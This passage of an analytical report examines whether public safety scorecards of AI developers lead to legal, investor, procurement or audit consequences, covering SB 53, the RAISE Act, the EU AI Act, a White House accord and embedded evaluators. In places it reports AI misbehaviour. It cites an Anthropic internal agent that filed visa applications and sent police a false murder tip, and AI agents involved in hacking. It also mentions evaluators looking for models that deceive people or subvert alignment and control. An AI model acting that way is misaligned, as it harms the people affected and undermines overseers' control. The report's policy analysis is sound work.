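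OpenAI's subpoenas also fit Terman's point about rivals. If the company could show that Musk was funding its critics, their complaints would look like a competitor's attack and be easier for staff and lawmakers to ignore. There doesn't seem to be any study of whether shaming has made an AI developer behave worse. xAI's falling grades are consistent with a backlash, but equally consistent with the company never having cared much about the index.

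Chinese developers may most resemble the governments in these studies, because they and their customers can treat American criticism as part of a national rivalry. DeepSeek can easily dismiss an F from an American nonprofit. The same criticism would be harder to dismiss if it came from Yi Zeng, the panel's reviewer in Beijing, but his grades are confidential, so outsiders don't know whether he agreed with the F.

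## When does a public judgement lead to binding consequences?

A company can ignore a naming body's verdict. The verdict leads to binding consequences only if a regulator, investor, customer or auditor acts on it. All four routes exist for AI developers, but each has gaps.

### Can breaking a promise break the law?

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A critic who shows that one of these developers ignored its framework may therefore have found evidence of a violation.

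The law also requires a public report with each new or substantially changed frontier model. In that report, large developers must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks, according to O'Melveny, a law firm. They must also report regularly to the state's emergency services office on the risks of using their models internally. The law bans misleading statements about compliance (Fortune, 2026).

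"Catastrophic" has a narrow meaning here. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Most of what a scorecard measures falls outside this definition. Grok's sexualised images, for example, wouldn't count.

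Similar duties exist elsewhere, or soon will:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When can officials enforce it? | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2026 |
| What can critics read? | The framework and a report on each new model | The company's safety protocols | Summaries, in some cases |
| How soon must a company report a serious incident? | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
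| Who can seek or impose a penalty? | The state attorney general | The state attorney general | The European Commission |
| What is the maximum? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's legislature approved a bill with fines of up to $10 million, rising to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's law before signing it in December 2025. The signed law creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

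The EU's code of practice works differently because signing it is voluntary. The AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and following the code is one way to show that they do. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to obey the Act. A signatory sends its full framework and model reports to the AI Office and publishes summaries only where they would help others assess or reduce the risks, so critics see less than the regulator does. If critics show that a signatory broke the code, they weaken its evidence that it complies with the Act, but they don't prove that it broke the Act.

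The fines vary widely. A $1 million penalty, even if it were certain, would not justify spending $5 million on the fix in the earlier invented example. An EU fine could reach €600 million for a company with €20 billion in annual revenue.

### Has anyone enforced these laws?

In February 2026, within six weeks of California's law taking effect, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that risk level, but the Midas Project said the safeguards didn't appear to be in place, Fortune reported.

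OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but admitted the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the safety report released with the model, which said the extra safeguards applied only if a high-risk model could also work alone for long periods. This is a weak defence, since a company that can reinterpret a rule on release day isn't really bound by it. But an ambiguous rule makes it hard for a prosecutor to prove a violation, and SB 53 excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

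Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, so the Midas Project couldn't take OpenAI to court itself. Its complaint doesn't appear to have led to any public action.

The dispute also shows how the law could make frameworks worse. SaferAI gives more marks for "we will" than for "we may consider", but "we will" is riskier under SB 53, so a cautious company lawyer would recommend the vaguer wording. The law also holds a company to a promise only until the company changes its framework, which it can weaken as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

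California did sue OpenAI later in the year, after the Hugging Face break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta first opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on the company, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In the suit, filed on 16 November, he alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

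California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety and of being a "public nuisance", according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is an old legal doctrine that covers harm to the community at large. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Derek Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations.

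This is the most serious legal action so far to follow public criticism of a frontier developer's safety practices. But it also followed a break-in with an identifiable victim, so we can infer little from it about whether a bad grade could lead to a lawsuit. The deception claim may matter more to naming bodies. If it succeeds, companies could be liable for false safety statements that no law required them to make, and critics' records of old promises could become useful evidence.

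As of early December 2026, there appear to have been no fines under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission has gone no further than asking companies questions.

Enforcement also needs staff who understand the technology. According to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Politics may also hinder enforcement. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against varying state laws, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls a "costly compliance regime". An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can direct federal lawyers to challenge one.

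California also won't name companies itself. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state, according to Latham & Watkins, another law firm. From 2027 the state will publish annual reports on these incidents and what whistleblowers have told the attorney general. But the law firm ZwillGen points out that the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers may learn how many serious incidents occurred but not which companies had them.

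### What have investors obtained?

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that scores large companies on social and environmental goals, has made the clearest attempt to turn a ranking into investor pressure. Its Digital Inclusion Benchmark covers 200 technology companies. In September 2022 the Alliance brought together 32 investors, who managed $6.9 trillion, and 12 civil society groups to press companies on ethical AI.

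The investors began by asking 44 companies to publish their AI principles, and 19 did so for the first time within about a year. PRI, an investor network, reported these figures in an awards case study based on the investors' own account.

The 19 is hard to interpret because the number of companies in the whole benchmark with published principles also rose by 19, from 33 in 2021 to 52 in September 2023. If these are the same companies, there was no net increase among the companies that the investors didn't contact. That would be strong evidence for the coalition's influence, but also surprising, because ChatGPT came out two months after the coalition launched and gave every technology company a reason to write an AI policy. The coalition may instead have counted every company that began publishing principles as a success.

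By 2024 the coalition had grown to 64 investors with $8.7 trillion. It now also wanted policies on respecting human rights, oversight of AI by the board and senior managers, and evidence that companies applied their principles to products. That evidence could include human rights impact assessments and a way for people harmed by AI to complain. Of the 80 companies it now targeted, 37 had answered its letters and 26 were in active talks. In September 2024, 71 of the benchmark's 200 companies had published principles.

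More than half of the companies could therefore ignore investors managing trillions of dollars, partly because the members hadn't agreed to act together if a company refused. The World Benchmarking Alliance doesn't recommend how to vote, and each investor decides for itself whether to act. Publishing principles also takes little effort, and the case study doesn't include figures for how many companies met the harder demands.

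Investors who want to force a change have to sell their shares, vote for a resolution or vote out directors. Most shareholder resolutions in the United States are only advisory. At Meta, outside shareholders would lose even if they all voted together, because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

### Does any buyer require a safety rating?

No public purchasing rule seems to refer to an AI safety rating yet. The US government does set conditions for the AI it buys, but they concern ideology. Under its 2025 AI plan, frontier models bought by federal agencies should reflect "objective truth" instead of "top-down" ideological bias (Skadden, *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, 2025). Trump signed an order on this in the month the plan was released.

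A large customer can set conditions for frontier developers, but those conditions can be whatever the customer wants. The Pentagon, for example, wanted fewer restrictions on Anthropic's models.

European public buyers would face a legal obstacle in using an existing scorecard. EU procurement law lets them require a label, such as an environmental one, only if its criteria are objectively verifiable and relate to the product they are buying. The AI Safety Index would probably fail both conditions, because its reviewers choose their own weights and it grades whole companies. A published test of a particular model would be much more likely to meet them.

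Companies have more freedom in what they demand from suppliers. Many already ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines a company's security controls. No general law requires one, but a supplier without one can lose the sale. The accountants' body AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company now combine these reports with a certification for AI agents that includes technical tests every three months, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. Safety ratings are probably more likely to enter contracts in this form than as letter grades for developers, because purchasing departments want to know whether the product they are buying passed a specific test.

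### What could an auditor settle that a scorecard can't?

Many disputes in AI safety are about facts that a company could show someone in an afternoon. For example, the Future of Life Institute couldn't find out whether anyone at Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' agreement. An auditor could read the governance records, interview the people involved and look for a case where someone had tried to halt one.

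*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that outside auditors check both companies' safety claims and their actual practices. The auditors would have access to model internals, training processes, governance records and information on how a company allocates its computing power. They would examine the whole organisation, including models used only by its staff, which public tests miss. A finding would expire automatically when the assumptions behind it stopped being true, for example after a major change to the model.

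The proposal has four assurance levels. At the first, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. At the second, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and look at risks across the company. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth. Brundage and colleagues describe the first as the best of current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth aren't feasible yet.

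An audit today could answer many questions that a scorecard has to leave blank, but it couldn't guarantee that the company hadn't hidden something important. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations would gain work if companies adopted the paper's proposal. The proposal may still be right, but regulators should get a second opinion before writing it into law.

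### The White House deadline

Six companies have promised to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to the date at a meeting with officials on 3 December, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The promise implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses them, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and ensures the company fixes any problems.

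The Accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their controls in place, so they could hire auditors a month before a standard to audit against is agreed. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

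The Accord also doesn't define who may audit or what makes an auditor independent. Desai warns that two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Her firm sells AI audits and might benefit from stricter rules on who can audit, but the criticism is sound. Under these terms, a company could hire the firm that designed its controls to judge whether they work.

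The administration came closer to giving an order in October. Anthropic had revealed that one of its internal agents tried to fill in visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. According to *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026), the White House then told frontier developers to disclose all known incidents of this kind immediately and help anyone affected. As with the California lawsuit, officials acted after a concrete incident.

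### Will the public see the audits?

Some audit reports become public, but apparently not because of the Accord. Under the Accord, reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires publication. Whether outsiders see anything therefore depends on what each company agrees with its auditor.

Anthropic has made the clearest promise. It has started giving a METR team "employee-like access", and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also using the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, which is a weaker choice because Accenture has a large partnership with Anthropic to bring Anthropic's models to business customers. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and practitioners, says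 that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company, a condition Accenture would probably fail.

OpenAI signed up four organisations in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert efforts to align or control them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This is useful because readers could otherwise assume that if Apollo found no problems, none existed. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own alignment tests and also plans to inform the public, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

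The access is narrower than OpenAI's chief executive promised in September, when he also called it "employee-like". None of the four organisations can read the company's internal Slack messages, and only two seem able to talk to employees, a safety researcher told NPR. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

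That restriction matters more at OpenAI than elsewhere, because the company had just fired three safety researchers in a dispute partly about contact with METR. Employees with bad news are the most likely to want to talk privately.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme plausibly meets the Accord but not the company's earlier voluntary pledge. If he is right, the government's standard is lower than what the company had already offered.

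An audit may describe weaknesses that an attacker could use, so it shouldn't always be published in full. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted version and giving the full report to the board, executives and sometimes a regulator. Giving the regulator a copy could make the audit binding. Otherwise, only the people who would have to pay for the fixes know the worst findings.

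### Would penalties corrupt the raters?

If a company can lose a contract or be fined because of a rating, it has much more reason to influence the rater, and the rater has more reason to avoid a harsh verdict. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, US rules restricted some institutions to investments with high credit ratings, while the sellers of those investments paid the agencies that rated them. The agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. In 2010 Congress told federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules. Competition for fees and poor financial models also contributed to the bad ratings, so it's hard to say how much the rules were to blame.

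The AI Safety Index would be a poor basis for penalties even if nobody tried to corrupt it. xAI failed by about 0.05 of a point, so a single reviewer could have changed the result. This hardly matters when an F only leads to an embarrassing headline, but if it excluded a company from government contracts, the company's lawyers would demand every reviewer's notes. Reviewers might then give a D- to avoid such demands.

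Evaluators already face political attacks. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some have drawn criticism for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Giving evaluators more power would bring more of these attacks, including some from companies that simply want a friendlier auditor.

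The capture problem seems at least partly fixable. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, even when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

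Auditing frontier AI is harder than measuring smoke, and there are too few auditors to assign them entirely at random. But the six companies could pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models like this, and for a body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation.

It is safer for a bad verdict from a scorecard or award to start an investigation than to trigger a penalty automatically. The naming body can then keep publishing on evidence that wouldn't satisfy a court, and the company loses only reputation until an official has checked the facts. For example, H&M was fined after press reports led the Hamburg commissioner to investigate.
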